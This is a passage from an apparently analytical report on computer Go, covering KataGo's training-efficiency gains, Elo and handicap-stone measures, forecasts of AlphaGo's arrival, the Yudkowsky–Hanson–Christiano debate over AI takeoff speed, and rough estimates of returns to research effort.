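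**Forced simulations.** Self-play programs add random noise to the move probabilities so that the search sometimes finds a good move that the network rated too low. KataGo gave each move it tried at least √(2PN) simulations, where P is the move's probability and N is the total number of simulations so far. A move with a probability of 1% gets at least 4 simulations in a search of 800. Most of these moves are bad, so KataGo removed the extra simulations from the training target unless the move had proved good.

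KataGo's network also predicted who would own each point on the board at the end of the game, and the winning margin. If a player loses because of one misjudged corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership target shows the network which corner it got wrong.

KataGo's network also learned to predict the opponent's next move. KataGo never used that prediction in play, but learning it improved the rest of the network.

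Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. At several places in its network, KataGo used global pooling, which computes the average and maximum of the network's internal signals over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. This helps in Go because a fight in one corner can depend on a threat in another.

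KataGo restored some of the hand-made, Go-specific inputs that AlphaGo Zero had dropped, such as liberties and ladders, and added small shortcuts for ending finished games.

Wu measured the effect of each change by training a version without it for about two days. The table gives the rating lost at equal computation, and how much more training the reduced version needed than the full version to reach the same rating.

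| Removed from KataGo | Elo lost | Training factor |
|---|---|---|
| Territory and score targets | 190 | 1.65 |
| Global pooling | 176 | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 |
| Varied search effort | 87 | 1.37 |
| Opponent's reply as a target | 74 | 1.30 |
| Forced simulations and their removal from the target | 53 | 1.25 |

No single change doubled efficiency. The six factors multiply to 9.1, which is 3.6 from the four changes that could apply to other games times 2.6 from the two specific to Go. Multiplying assumes that the changes' effects do not overlap, and Wu did not train a version with all six removed.

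The total of 50 is about 5.5 times 9.1. Wu thinks that several of the changes would have helped more in a longer run, and that engineering differences account for some of the rest. Network size probably also contributed. KataGo began with a network that needed about 1/24 as much computation per evaluation as its final one, and enlarged it in stages, while ELF used its full-sized network from the first game. Leela Zero had also started small. Wu did not test the effect of starting small separately.

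Nobody has measured whether ELF was as efficient as AlphaZero, so the eightfold gain from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero can't reliably be multiplied by KataGo's fiftyfold gain over ELF to give a 400-fold gain in under two years. ELF was built to reproduce the method, not to save compute, so some of the fiftyfold gain probably came from ELF's inefficiency.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still calls KataGo the closest practical precedent for self-play training with little compute. It cautions, though, that the best way to divide computing between more games and deeper searches may differ in chess, where games are shorter.

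### KataGo's later runs

KataGo's runs are the best evidence on whether gains slowed, because one project kept records on the same kind of hardware. Its published history describes three private runs. The February 2019 run used up to 35 processors for seven days and ended just above human level. The run that began in May passed that strength in three and a half days on at most 28 processors, cutting the processor time needed by a factor of up to 2.5 in about three months. The third run began in December 2019 and passed the second run's final strength in 12 to 14 days instead of 19. The project estimates that efficiency improved 1.5 to 2 times overall between those two runs, in about seven months. The time for efficiency to double therefore rose from roughly two months to between seven and twelve.

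The third run then continued until June 2020. The table tracks that run's strongest network, with processor-days calculated from the number of machines the project reports for each stage.

| Day of training | Processor-days | Elo | Elo gained per day since previous row | Elo gained per tenfold computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 450 | 959 | | |
| 38.5 | 1,280 | 1293 | 14.5 | 730 |
| 64.5 | 2,480 | 1524 | 8.9 | 810 |
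| 117 | 4,890 | 1687 | 3.1 | 550 |
| 157 | 6,730 | 1919 | 5.8 | 1,670 |

The gain per day fell by almost four-fifths between the second row and the fourth. The gain per tenfold increase in computation fell much less, in line with the experiments on Hex and other small games. In the Life in 19x19 forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, Wu (posting as lightvector) wrote that Elo also grows roughly with the logarithm of thinking time and of model size.

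The ratings compare networks at an equal number of simulations, which favours the later, larger ones. A 20-block network trained alongside the 40-block one was 158 points weaker on day 117, so about that much of the gain came with slower play. Progress is also hard to date from the last row. The rating had not moved for a month when the developers reduced the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights. The best network then gained 229 points in under two weeks, though most of the learning behind that gain had presumably happened earlier.

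In November 2020 the KataGo project opened a public training run to which volunteers contribute games. By autumn 2026, 1,271 contributors had uploaded 73.6 million games, according to KataGo's training site, compared with 4.2 million for the whole June 2019 run. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the computation used for KataGo's then-latest networks at more than 15,000 processor-days, about 30 times the 2019 figure.

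Methods also kept improving, mostly in small steps. *KataGo v1.7.0 is released* describes a search improvement that added perhaps 20 to 60 Elo points to many networks. Lightvector's *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* reports a gain of about 75 points with the same network. Tian and colleagues found that doubling ELF's search added about 200 points, while doubling the search of older tree-search programs had added about 100. A 75-point gain is therefore equivalent to using 1.3 to 1.7 times as much computing in play.

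Changes to the network brought larger gains. In the same forum thread, Vargo played a newer 18-block design against KataGo's 60-block network at one second a move, and the smaller network won 43 games to 7. PC_Screen got a score of 65–35 against the strongest 40-block network. These are differences of about 315 and 110 Elo points, though they come from single tests on home computers and the networks were trained differently.

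KataGo has since added transformers, the network design behind language models, which its developers describe as much stronger for the same amount of computation. An independent paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, reports a smaller gain. Mixing transformer blocks into a residual network raised its win rate in 19×19 Go from 53.6% to 60.9%, or about 50 Elo points.

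Playing strength has risen roughly in proportion to the logarithm of computation, so each additional unit of computation has brought a smaller gain. It is harder to judge whether gains per unit of human effort have also slowed, because the project publishes its games and processors but not its developers' hours.

### The strongest programs and the best humans in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, by then the world number one, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with two handicap stones. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that the handicap was worth about 18 points on the board and that KataGo examined some 26,000 variations within its 20-second limit. Shin lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5.

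Shin had put his chances at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones, and that Shin, who had studied KataGo for months, still was not confident he could consistently beat it with two stones. Three games are too few to establish the size of the gap, and studying the program beforehand had also inflated people's results against programs in the 1990s.

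If two stones is about right, Wedd's conversion puts KataGo at 10 or 11 amateur dan. DolBaram was 5 or 6 dan in March 2015, so the best programs gained about five ranks in eleven years, less than half the rate of one stone a year that Grace found before AlphaGo. Much of that gain came in the first two years. Human players have also improved. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, said that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult.

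Chosun Online also reports an estimate that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need a three-stone handicap to play KataGo on equal terms. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero 1,446 Elo points above the version that beat Lee Sedol. If KataGo is at least as strong as AlphaGo Zero, each stone is worth at least 480 Elo points, about twice as much as among strong amateurs, so the decade's progress looks large in Elo but modest in stones.

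### Elo among superhuman programs

Because Elo has no fixed zero, projects report very different numbers for programs of similar strength. In the *Leela Zero progress thread*, one user reported that Leela Zero had reached 13,400, and another guessed that it was near AlphaGo Master in strength, which DeepMind rated at 4858. In the KataGo thread, lightvector and ez4u discussed a network from early in KataGo's public run that was rated about 13,227, although the run had started from networks rated near 1,900 in the project's earlier table.

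Self-play can inflate a rating by different amounts depending on how often a team measures. Tian and colleagues rated ELF's training run by matching each saved version against the one before, and got a higher final rating when they saved versions twice as often. A full tournament also revealed a stretch, missed by that method, in which the program had become weaker against its own earlier versions. KataGo's public run avoids part of the problem by playing many different pairs of networks, but according to its site, the ratings may still be mildly inflated because the networks play only each other.

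A more basic limit is that a program can have an Elo rating far above every human's and still lose to an opponent trained to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* found such opponents for KataGo, and the developers responded by adding examples of the weakness to its training. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a year later the strongest KataGo network still lost 91% of its games to a new opponent of this kind. On the Elo scale, that result would make the new opponent about 400 points stronger than KataGo. But Elo assumes that one number per player predicts the result against anyone, which is false here. A rating measures average strength against the usual opponents and doesn't rule out exploitable faults, and gains in A have the same limit.

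### How far a few comparisons reach

The record since 2017 contains four comparisons of training cost.

| Comparison | Strength reached | Saving | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | AlphaGo Zero | about 8, uncertain | about a year, or two months |
| ELF OpenGo to KataGo | ELF's final network | about 50 | about a year |
| KataGo, February to May 2019 | just above human | up to 2.5 | 3 months |
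| KataGo, May to December 2019 | slightly above ELF | 1.5 to 2 | 7 months |

These results show that the computation needed to reach a given strength can fall very quickly just after a new paradigm appears, and that one person with a few dozen processors could find a large part of the improvement.

However, these comparisons do not form a single series, because they come from different teams and measure the saving at different playing strengths, which affects its size. For example, Wu's advantage over Leela Zero was larger early in training than later, though bugs in Leela Zero's first months explain part of this. Projects that succeeded and published are also overrepresented in the record.

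Even the two comparisons within KataGo cannot determine how fast ideas were getting harder to find. At face value, A rose 2.5-fold in three months and then 1.5- to 2-fold in the next seven. If research effort stayed constant, the Jones law predicts a 2.4-fold gain in the second period with β = 1, which is too high, and a 1.7-fold gain with β = 2, which fits. But if effort fell by half in the second period and λ = 1, then β = 1 also predicts a 1.7-fold gain. Distinguishing the two cases would require a record of how much work went into KataGo in 2019, and the number of processors is not a substitute.

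## Forecasts and the dispute over whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Programmers improved the new methods quickly once they had them, as KataGo's falling costs show. Whether those methods broke with the past depends on what people had reason to expect from the earlier record. Several people made forecasts before 2016. Afterwards Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano, who disagree about how suddenly AI will advance, argued over what AlphaGo implied, drawing mostly on the same facts about Go.

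### Forecasts made before 2016

The forecasts were about when a program would beat the best human players without a handicap. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017, so either date can be used to judge the forecasts.

Wei's *Notch one more for computers* quotes a New York Times forecast from 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, that Go might take computers another hundred years or more.

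In August 2008, after MoGo beat the professional Myungwan Kim with nine handicap stones, a member of the computer-go mailing list forecast when programs would catch up with top professionals, assuming that only hardware would improve. The post, *How long until a computer beats a pro*, starts from a MoGo programmer's remark that the program won 63% of games against a copy with half the computing power. The poster took doubling the computing power to be worth half a stone, so a full stone needed four times the power, or about four years of faster chips. Kim judged MoGo to be 2 or 3 dan, six or seven ranks below a top professional, so programs would catch up between 2032 and 2036. They took about a third of that time, mainly because software improved too.

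Programs were in fact gaining ranks much faster. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists Zen's rank on the KGS server as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. According to Brundage, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend as of 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. At Zen's pace of four ranks in three years, gaining the five ranks from 4 dan to 9 dan would also take just under four years.

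Yamashita's date of 2015 was one year too early for the Lee match and two for the Ke match. No other forecast that named a date came as close, but it came close only because another team arrived with a different method. The trend behind the forecast did not last. Zen's progress slowed after 2012, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have adjusted his calculation if he had repeated it in early 2015. In mid-2016 Uberdude reported in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* that Zen had beaten a 6-dan professional who gave it two stones. By Wedd's conversion, that puts Zen at 6 or 7 dan five years after the forecast, two or three ranks below the best humans.

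People who wrote Go programs were more cautious. Olivier Teytaud of the MoGo team told Shotwell (2010), in *2010 Super Computer Go*, that even a seven-stone handicap was too small for a program playing a top professional. Zen won with four stones less than two years later. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, still called programs "by far weaker" than the best players, although the gap had narrowed a great deal. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told Wired that a win without a handicap might take ten years, but added that he did not like to make predictions. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant role in a program that beat the best humans, but AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search.

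In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also wrote that programs had been gaining about 1 dan a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about ten years. That implies a gap of about ten ranks. Wedd's conversion of the handicap games gives a gap of three or four ranks, which at Bostrom's rate would have put the win in about 2018. DeepMind rated Crazy Stone at 1,929 and Ke Jie's Elo rating was about 3,700, a gap of nearly eight ranks at 230 points per rank, which would have put the win in about 2022.

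Silver and colleagues wrote, when they announced AlphaGo in January 2016, that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. Brundage objects that nobody had surveyed experts properly and that opinion was divided. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. The game-AI specialist Alex Champandard recalled a gathering about a year before AlphaGo at which experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. That forecast depended on a company making such an effort, whereas the people extrapolating ranks had assumed that effort would continue as before.

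| Forecast | Made | Method | Expected date | Error against 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1997 | opinion | 2097 or later | 80 years or more too late |
| Mailing-list calculation | 2008 | hardware only | 2032–2036 | 15 to 20 years too late |
| Yamashita | 2011 | trend in strength | 2015 | 1 to 2 years too early |
| Coulom | 2014 | opinion | about 2024 | 7 to 8 years too late |
| Bostrom | 2014 | 1 dan a year | about 2024 | 7 to 8 years too late |
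| Bowling | 2015 | opinion, as an upper limit | by 2020 | correct |
| View that Silver and colleagues reported | 2016 | unspecified opinion | 2025 or later | 8 years or more too late |

Brundage concludes that extrapolations did better than gut feelings. The list of forecasts is too short to show that, since Bostrom also extrapolated and missed by as much as Coulom.

Even after DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, forecasters were unsure whether AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol. Just before the match, forecasts on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus put its chances at 65% and 64%. Yudkowsky later recalled a figure of about 20%, but said he meant a select group of forecasters with strong records, not everyone who used the sites. At the start of 2017, Brundage was 90% confident that no human would defeat AlphaGo that year. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he calls this a safe bet in hindsight,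 though perhaps not an obvious one at the time, since Lee had won a game the year before.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008, Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Hanson debated whether AI would improve gradually across the whole economy or very quickly within one system, which they called "foom". When DeepMind announced AlphaGo, Yudkowsky wrote that it had beaten the trend in computer Go by at least a decade. He had earlier told people privately that a neural network performing far above trend at Go would be a warning sign. In his view, the result showed that a new algorithmic idea can produce a sudden gain even when no AI system is improving itself.

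Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as further support for his view. His *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* argues that Hanson's position relied on three barriers to fast progress: accumulated knowledge of each subject, specialised components from many companies, and the difficulty of one laboratory getting far ahead of the rest. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better than its predecessors with a simpler design, and it came from one laboratory. Within two years, programs went from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human, a speed that Yudkowsky attributes to an improved and simplified architecture. He also admits that he lost money betting against such fast progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

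Others agreed that AlphaGo contained little new technique. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* described it as a combination of known neural-network and machine-learning methods, superb engineering and fairly standard hardware. If so, either a small amount of new technique produced a large gain, as Yudkowsky holds, or a great deal of engineering did. AlphaGo's design and its result aren't enough to tell which.

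Hanson accepts that innovations by small, secretive teams can be lumpy, meaning that some bring far more gain for the effort than others, but he thinks large lumps are rare and most value comes from many small ones. A nation's economy grows more steadily than a firm because it combines the work of many teams, and he argues that a system with human-level ability at most economically important tasks would resemble a nation more than a product. A Go program's range of abilities is closer to that of an ordinary software product, so one large gain in Go is not an outlier. He asked those who disagreed to compile a dataset of software projects and show that some class of AI programs had larger or more general lumps than the rest.

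After AlphaGo Zero came out, Hanson compared it to earlier simple tools that outperform humans at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression. He expected researchers to find more such tools, but argued that broad ability would still require complex combinations of many of them, so one more was weak evidence either way. A reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had improved by removing complexity, the opposite of what Hanson's argument predicts. KataGo partly supports Hanson, because it trained more efficiently after Wu restored some Go-specific inputs, and its measured efficiency gains came from six moderate changes.

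Progress in the board game Arimaa fits Hanson's picture better than progress in Go does. The program that first beat the leading human Arimaa players gained about 400 Elo points in its last year of development. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many smaller ones added the rest. Adding the value network to AlphaGo brought 474 points, more than the Arimaa program gained in that whole year. Gains from single changes in Go were therefore large by this standard, though DeepMind's component tests show several large gains rather than one.

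Yudkowsky's point about a single laboratory is weaker. Facebook's ELF OpenGo was beating top professionals about six months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind had a long lead, but once it explained the method, a rival with enough computing power could follow quickly. A laboratory that kept its method secret might have stayed ahead longer.

### Christiano's count of stones

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over Hanson's side of the debate and expects AI progress to be mostly continuous. He argued about Go with Yudkowsky in a September 2021 conversation that included the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. In the transcript, Christiano starts from Grace's estimate that programs had gained about one stone a year, which he applies to 1980 through 2015. Programs were at about 4 or 5 dan in 2012. He estimates that the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui four years later was four or five stones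 stronger, and he attributes one of those stones to greater computing power during play. The best humans were only one or two stones above that version, so in his view beating them was not a large departure from the trend.

Christiano then said this count understated the jump, because the version that beat Fan Hui was a prototype that DeepMind was still improving quickly. He put DeepMind's best later system about eight stones above the prototype, which left programs seven to ten stones ahead of trend. He credited about three of those stones to computing power and settled on an estimate of five or six years ahead of schedule.

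Yudkowsky questioned the use of stones as the unit, suspecting that someone had picked a measure in hindsight that made the record seem predictable. He also wondered whether any player could be eight stones stronger than AlphaGo, since he would not have been shocked if a perfect player could not beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones. Christiano replied that Grace had published her trend before AlphaGo, and that by a "stone" he meant a fixed Elo gap, the 230 points that DeepMind equates with an amateur rank.

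He then recalculated in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs. (He called it AlphaZero, but the rating he used belongs to AlphaGo Zero.) That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates rating gaps, which left seven to nine years. His final best guess was about ten.

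Within one conversation, Christiano's estimate of AlphaGo's timing went from almost on schedule to ten years ahead as he changed the unit of measurement and the version of the program. His last figure is close to what Yudkowsky claimed in January 2016, although Yudkowsky was writing about a much weaker program. By the end they differed little about Go itself. Christiano thinks that Go programs could improve so fast because very few people had invested in Go, and that technologies improve more steadily once they matter economically and attract more investment. He cites chess engines, which have had far more development and improved more smoothly. Yudkowsky expects progress in advanced AI to be more like progress in Go.

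*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, blogger Scott Alexander's summary of their debate, calls AlphaGo a real discontinuity. It also presents Yudkowsky's general argument about units, which supposes that an AI system's IQ triples every year but people can measure it only indirectly. Going from 5 to 15 produces an obscure paper, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of improvement is the same. Someone who later finds the right measure will draw a smooth curve, but nobody had that curve when it would have been useful.

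### Units and starting dates

Shin Jin-seo's games with KataGo in 2026 suggest that the best programs are only about two stones ahead of the best human, while DeepMind's Elo ratings imply a lead of about six at 230 points a stone. Christiano's "stones" above human level are converted Elo points, and Yudkowsky was right to doubt that they were handicap stones.

Measured in actual handicap stones, AlphaGo's jump above the trend looks small, and it had disappeared by 2026 because programs had gained less than half a stone a year since 2015. But if even a perfect player can give a top professional only a few stones, no trend in handicap stones could have continued for long. The trend is therefore not a useful benchmark at the strengths where AlphaGo Zero was furthest ahead.

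Elo has no such ceiling near human level, although the top ratings depend on games that DeepMind's programs played against one another. With Elo, the starting date matters a great deal. DeepMind rated Crazy Stone in 2015 and listed it at 6 dan on KGS, a rank that Zen had already held in 2012, so Crazy Stone's Elo rating of 1929 can be treated as the state of the art in either year. The table compares DeepMind's ratings with Christiano's trend of 200 points a year, without correcting for hardware.

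| Program | Elo above Crazy Stone | Years ahead of trend, starting in mid-2012 | Years ahead of trend, starting in October 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, one machine, October 2015 | 961 | 1.5 | 5 |
| AlphaGo, many machines, October 2015 | 1,211 | 3 | 6 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 1,810 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 3,256 | 11 | 14 |

The period in which AlphaGo caught up includes three years of slow progress if it is measured from 2012, but only the catching up if it is measured from 2015. The choice of program matters even more and accounts for most of the difference between Christiano's first and last estimates.

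The slope of the trend before AlphaGo is uncertain. If programs were 5 or 6 dan in 2012, they had three or four ranks to gain before they matched the best humans. At one rank a year, they would have done so in 2015 or 2016. At the average pace from 2006 to 2012, when programs gained ten ranks, they would have done so in about 2014, and at Zen's pace after 2012, in 2019 or 2020. AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in 2016 was therefore somewhere between two years late and four years early. Starting the trend in 1980 would not narrow this range, because estimates of programs' strength before they played on KGS are poor.

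Yudkowsky also doubted the starting level, suspecting that programs had earned their 5-dan ranks under narrow conditions such as very fast games. A contributor to *Computers reach 6d on KGS* recorded that Zen reached 5 dan with 15 seconds a move in June 2011, and again in January 2012 with 20 minutes a player and then 30 seconds a move. Slower games therefore delayed the rank by about six months, too little to change the comparison.

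More recently, Alexander described programs as going from never having won a game against a professional to overwhelming world champion in six months. One critic replied that this leaves out 2011 to 2015, when programs played at about the level of the strongest amateurs and some people trained against them. The critic added that Lee was probably right to think he could beat the October 2015 version of AlphaGo, which beat Fan Hui. The ratings support the point about Lee. If he was at about 3500, as Brundage's projection assumes, he would have won nearly 90% of games against that version.

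"The strongest amateurs" is a little generous to the programs of those years, since the 6-dan amateur Dickhut won his matches against both Crazy Stone and Zen. For handicap games, computer-go.info counts a win as evidence that a program was at most one rank below the level the handicap implies, and a loss as evidence that it was at most one rank above. By that rule, the win with four stones and the loss with three in March 2015 place the best programs anywhere from about 4 to 7 dan. Both sides can accept that programs before AlphaGo were strong amateurs, several stones below the best professionals.

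### Hardware and unpublished progress

Christiano's trend of one stone a year includes gains from faster hardware, which Grace credited with about half of the progress. If hardware is removed from AlphaGo's gain, it has to be removed from the trend too, which leaves about half a stone a year, or two stones over four years. In Christiano's first count, AlphaGo's software accounts for three or four stones over the same period. That would make software progress up to twice as fast as usual, whereas his comparison showed almost no break.

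The same correction enlarges AlphaGo Zero's lead. If its hardware was worth a thousand times the computing power that Crazy Stone used, then at 100 Elo points per doubling, hardware explains about 1,000 of the 3,256 points. If software had been adding 100 points a year, the other 2,250 represent more than 22 years of software progress, which DeepMind achieved in two to five years. The calculation covers only the hardware used in play, not training, for which earlier programs provide no trend.

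Hardware cannot account for AlphaGo Zero's lead on these assumptions, but it could account for most of the first AlphaGo's. With one graphics processor, the first AlphaGo was 252 points above Crazy Stone, equal to about two and a half years of software progress at the same rate. Measured from 2012, that put it slightly behind the trend. The single-processor version was a poor test of the method, so it remains unclear how far ahead of trend the software was in October 2015.

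When DeepMind announced AlphaGo in January 2016, the strength of the best publicly known program rose by four or five ranks in a day. DeepMind has not published dated ratings for the versions that led up to AlphaGo, so progress inside the company could have been fairly smooth or could have come in a few large steps.

Other work suggests that the public trend had started to turn upwards without DeepMind, and that a very small team could get part of the gain by adding neural networks to tree search. Brundage notes that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range on KGS in January 2016, reportedly because its author had added neural networks. Facebook's DarkForest, with one or two people working on it, gained two or three ranks in a few months and held a solid 5 dan. Its developers also described further improvements that they could readily make.

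## Research effort in computer Go and the returns it implies

Christiano attributes the speed of progress in Go to how few people had invested in it, which is a claim about research input, I. The naive estimate of the returns to research, r, also depends on I, because it divides the growth of software efficiency, A, by the growth of I. Nobody kept a continuous record of the effort that went into Go programs. The surviving evidence consists of lists of program authors, tournament entries, a few descriptions of teams, and counts of AI papers in general.

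### The people who wrote Go programs

Most Go programs before AlphaGo came from very small teams. Of the fourteen programs Grace named in 2013, individuals or pairs wrote nine, including Zen, Crazy Stone and Many Faces of Go, and university groups wrote five, including MoGo and Fuego. She did not give the size of the groups, but if each had three to five members, between 24 and 43 people wrote the fourteen programs. This headcount is weak evidence of hours worked. Grace points out that even when a program has a single author, it is unclear how much time that person spends on it and how much of the insight comes from a wider community.

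Tournament entries are the closest thing to a yearly measure of research effort, and computer-go.info lists them up to 2017. The Ing Cup drew between 9 and 17 programs every year from 1988 to 2000, with no clear trend. For later years, the table shows entries in the main annual tournament in Japan (the Gifu Challenge in 2006, then the UEC Cup) and the full-board event at the Computer Olympiad, along with the average number of entries in each year's regular tournaments on the KGS server, on boards of all sizes.

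| Year | Main Japanese tournament | Computer Olympiad | KGS average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 17 | 6 | |
| 2008 | 28 | 13 | |
| 2010 | 28 | 8 | 13.3 |
| 2011 | 16 | 8 | 11.1 |
| 2013 | 21 | 6 | 7.4 |
| 2014 | 16 | | 6.4 |
| 2015 | 22 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 2016 | 32 | not recorded | 5.0 |
| 2017 | 30 | | 5.0 |

The Japanese and Olympiad figures for Go up to 2013 support Grace's assumption that the number of people working on a problem stays fairly stable over a few years. The Japanese tournament had about as many entrants in 2011 as in 2006, even though the best programs gained most of their ten ranks in between. After 2013 the trends diverged, with entries doubling in Japan between 2014 and 2016 but falling on KGS.

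The number of tournament entries also depends on things that have little to do with research. Another Japanese event, the FOST Cup, had 40 entrants in 1997 and 19 a year later, and it is unlikely that half the programmers gave up. According to Coulom's *Crazy Stone wins First UEC Cup*, the Gifu Challenge ended because it lacked sponsor support. The UEC Cup replaced it in 2007 and drew 27 programs, ten more than Gifu's last edition. Entry counts also give a student's program the same weight as a company's, and they leave out AlphaGo, which never entered any of these tournaments. A yearly count of papers on computer Go would be a useful check, but nobody seems to have published one.

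The effort behind the strongest public program hardly changed. *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS* lists Zen as annual champion from 2011 to 2017, and Grace counts Zen among the programs written by one or two people.

### AlphaGo's team and its computers

Brundage estimated that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's DarkForest. He knew of no earlier Go program with a team that large, and compared the project to Deep Blue and to Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system. Relative to a leading program with one or two authors, the effort rose by a factor of 7.5 to 20.

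Brundage thinks observers should allow for the size of DeepMind's team before deciding how remarkable AlphaGo was, because a large team of experts ought to make progress on a problem that small teams had worked on before. He suggests tracking the state of the art separately for small teams with modest computing resources and for large teams with enormous ones. On that view, comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes the two. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing Atari program to Go and done equally well.

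DeepMind's researchers also had far more computing power. Brundage looked for the hardware that other Go programs used and found none with more than about 36 ordinary processors, although DarkForest's largest version used 64 graphics processors. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors for play, but DeepMind has not published how much computing power its experiments used.

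*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI laboratories, counts computing power as part of research input. It averages the growth rates of human researchers, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research, weighting each by its share of spending. In Go, the third input was zero. If the team behind the leading program grew tenfold, its experimental computing grew a thousandfold, and each took half of the budget, research input rose by the average of 3.3 and 10 doublings. This is 6.7 doublings, or about a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for people alone.

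### Research borrowed from outside Go

Counting people who wrote Go programs leaves out the researchers who developed the deep networks that AlphaGo used. Erdil and colleagues list research in adjacent fields among the inputs a count can miss. They cite Bloom and colleagues, who wanted to study the falling price of light. The price had fallen because of better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and Bloom and colleagues dropped the case because they did not know how to build a series of all the relevant research.

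Counting every deep-learning researcher would overstate the effort that went into computer Go. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that a domain can be drawn too narrowly, leaving out labour that drove progress, or too broadly, including labour that did not. Deep learning was a much larger field than computer Go. *Deep learning, deep change?* (2018) used the words in the abstracts of about 134,000 computer-science papers on the preprint server arXiv to class some 15,000 of them as deep learning. These made up 3% of the total before 2012 and 15% afterwards. Most had no bearing on Go, but a few, such as those on residual networks, added hundreds of Elo points to the strength of DeepMind's Go programs.

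The growth rate of the broad input depends on the series used. Erdil and colleagues counted how many people wrote papers on deep learning for computer vision. They report that efficiency in vision doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022, or 1.33 times a year, with a naive r of 1.45. Dividing 1.33 by 1.45 gives 0.92 doublings a year in the number of authors, or growth of 89% a year. The same calculation gives 58% a year for authors on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, between 2015 and 2019.

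*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) contains series that grew more slowly. AI papers on arXiv rose from 5,478 in 2015 to 34,736 in 2020, or 45% a year. Peer-reviewed AI publications rose nearly twelvefold between 2000 and 2019, or 14% a year. In another database, the number of AI conference papers was only 9% higher in 2019 than in 2010. Choosing that last series could by itself produce a high r for Go.

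### Naive estimates for four windows

No published estimate of r for Go appears to exist. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work by Erdil and colleagues, covers computer chess, computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and solvers for logic problems (SAT), but not Go. The estimates below were therefore calculated for this report from the ratings and counts described above, and no one has tested them against independent data.

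Counting in doublings keeps the arithmetic simple. Where E is the gain in Elo points, H the number of times the computing power used in play doubled, and I₁ and I₂ the research input at the start and end of the window,

r = (E/100 − H) / log₂(I₂/I₁)

The numerator is the number of times A doubled, calculated from Grace's finding that tree-search programs gain 100 Elo points per doubling of computing power. That figure is uncertain at high playing strength. The length of the window cancels out.

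Between 2006 and 2012 the best programs gained ten ranks. The middle of that range is 1 dan, where a rank is worth about 174 points, so E is 1,740, equivalent to 17.4 doublings of computing power. If computers doubled in power every one to two years, hardware accounts for 3 to 6 of these doublings and software for the other 11.4 to 14.4. This understates the true gain in A, because it assumes that the hand-written programs of 2006 could have used extra computing power, which they could not.

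The number of Go programmers barely changed over those years. Entries in the main Japanese tournament went from 17 to 16 in 2011 or, at most, 21 in 2013. With 16 entries, research input fell, so the denominator of r is negative and the estimate is meaningless. With 21, input doubled 0.3 times and r is at least 37. Assuming much more growth than was recorded gives a lower bound. If entries had reached 28, the highest figure in the period, and the average team had doubled in size, input would have risen 3.3-fold, or 1.72 doublings, and r would be at least 6.6. If input is measured by the size of the leading team, and that team went from one person to two, r is at least 11. Peer-reviewed AI papers, a broad measure of input, doubled 1.13 times, which gives an r of 10 to 13.

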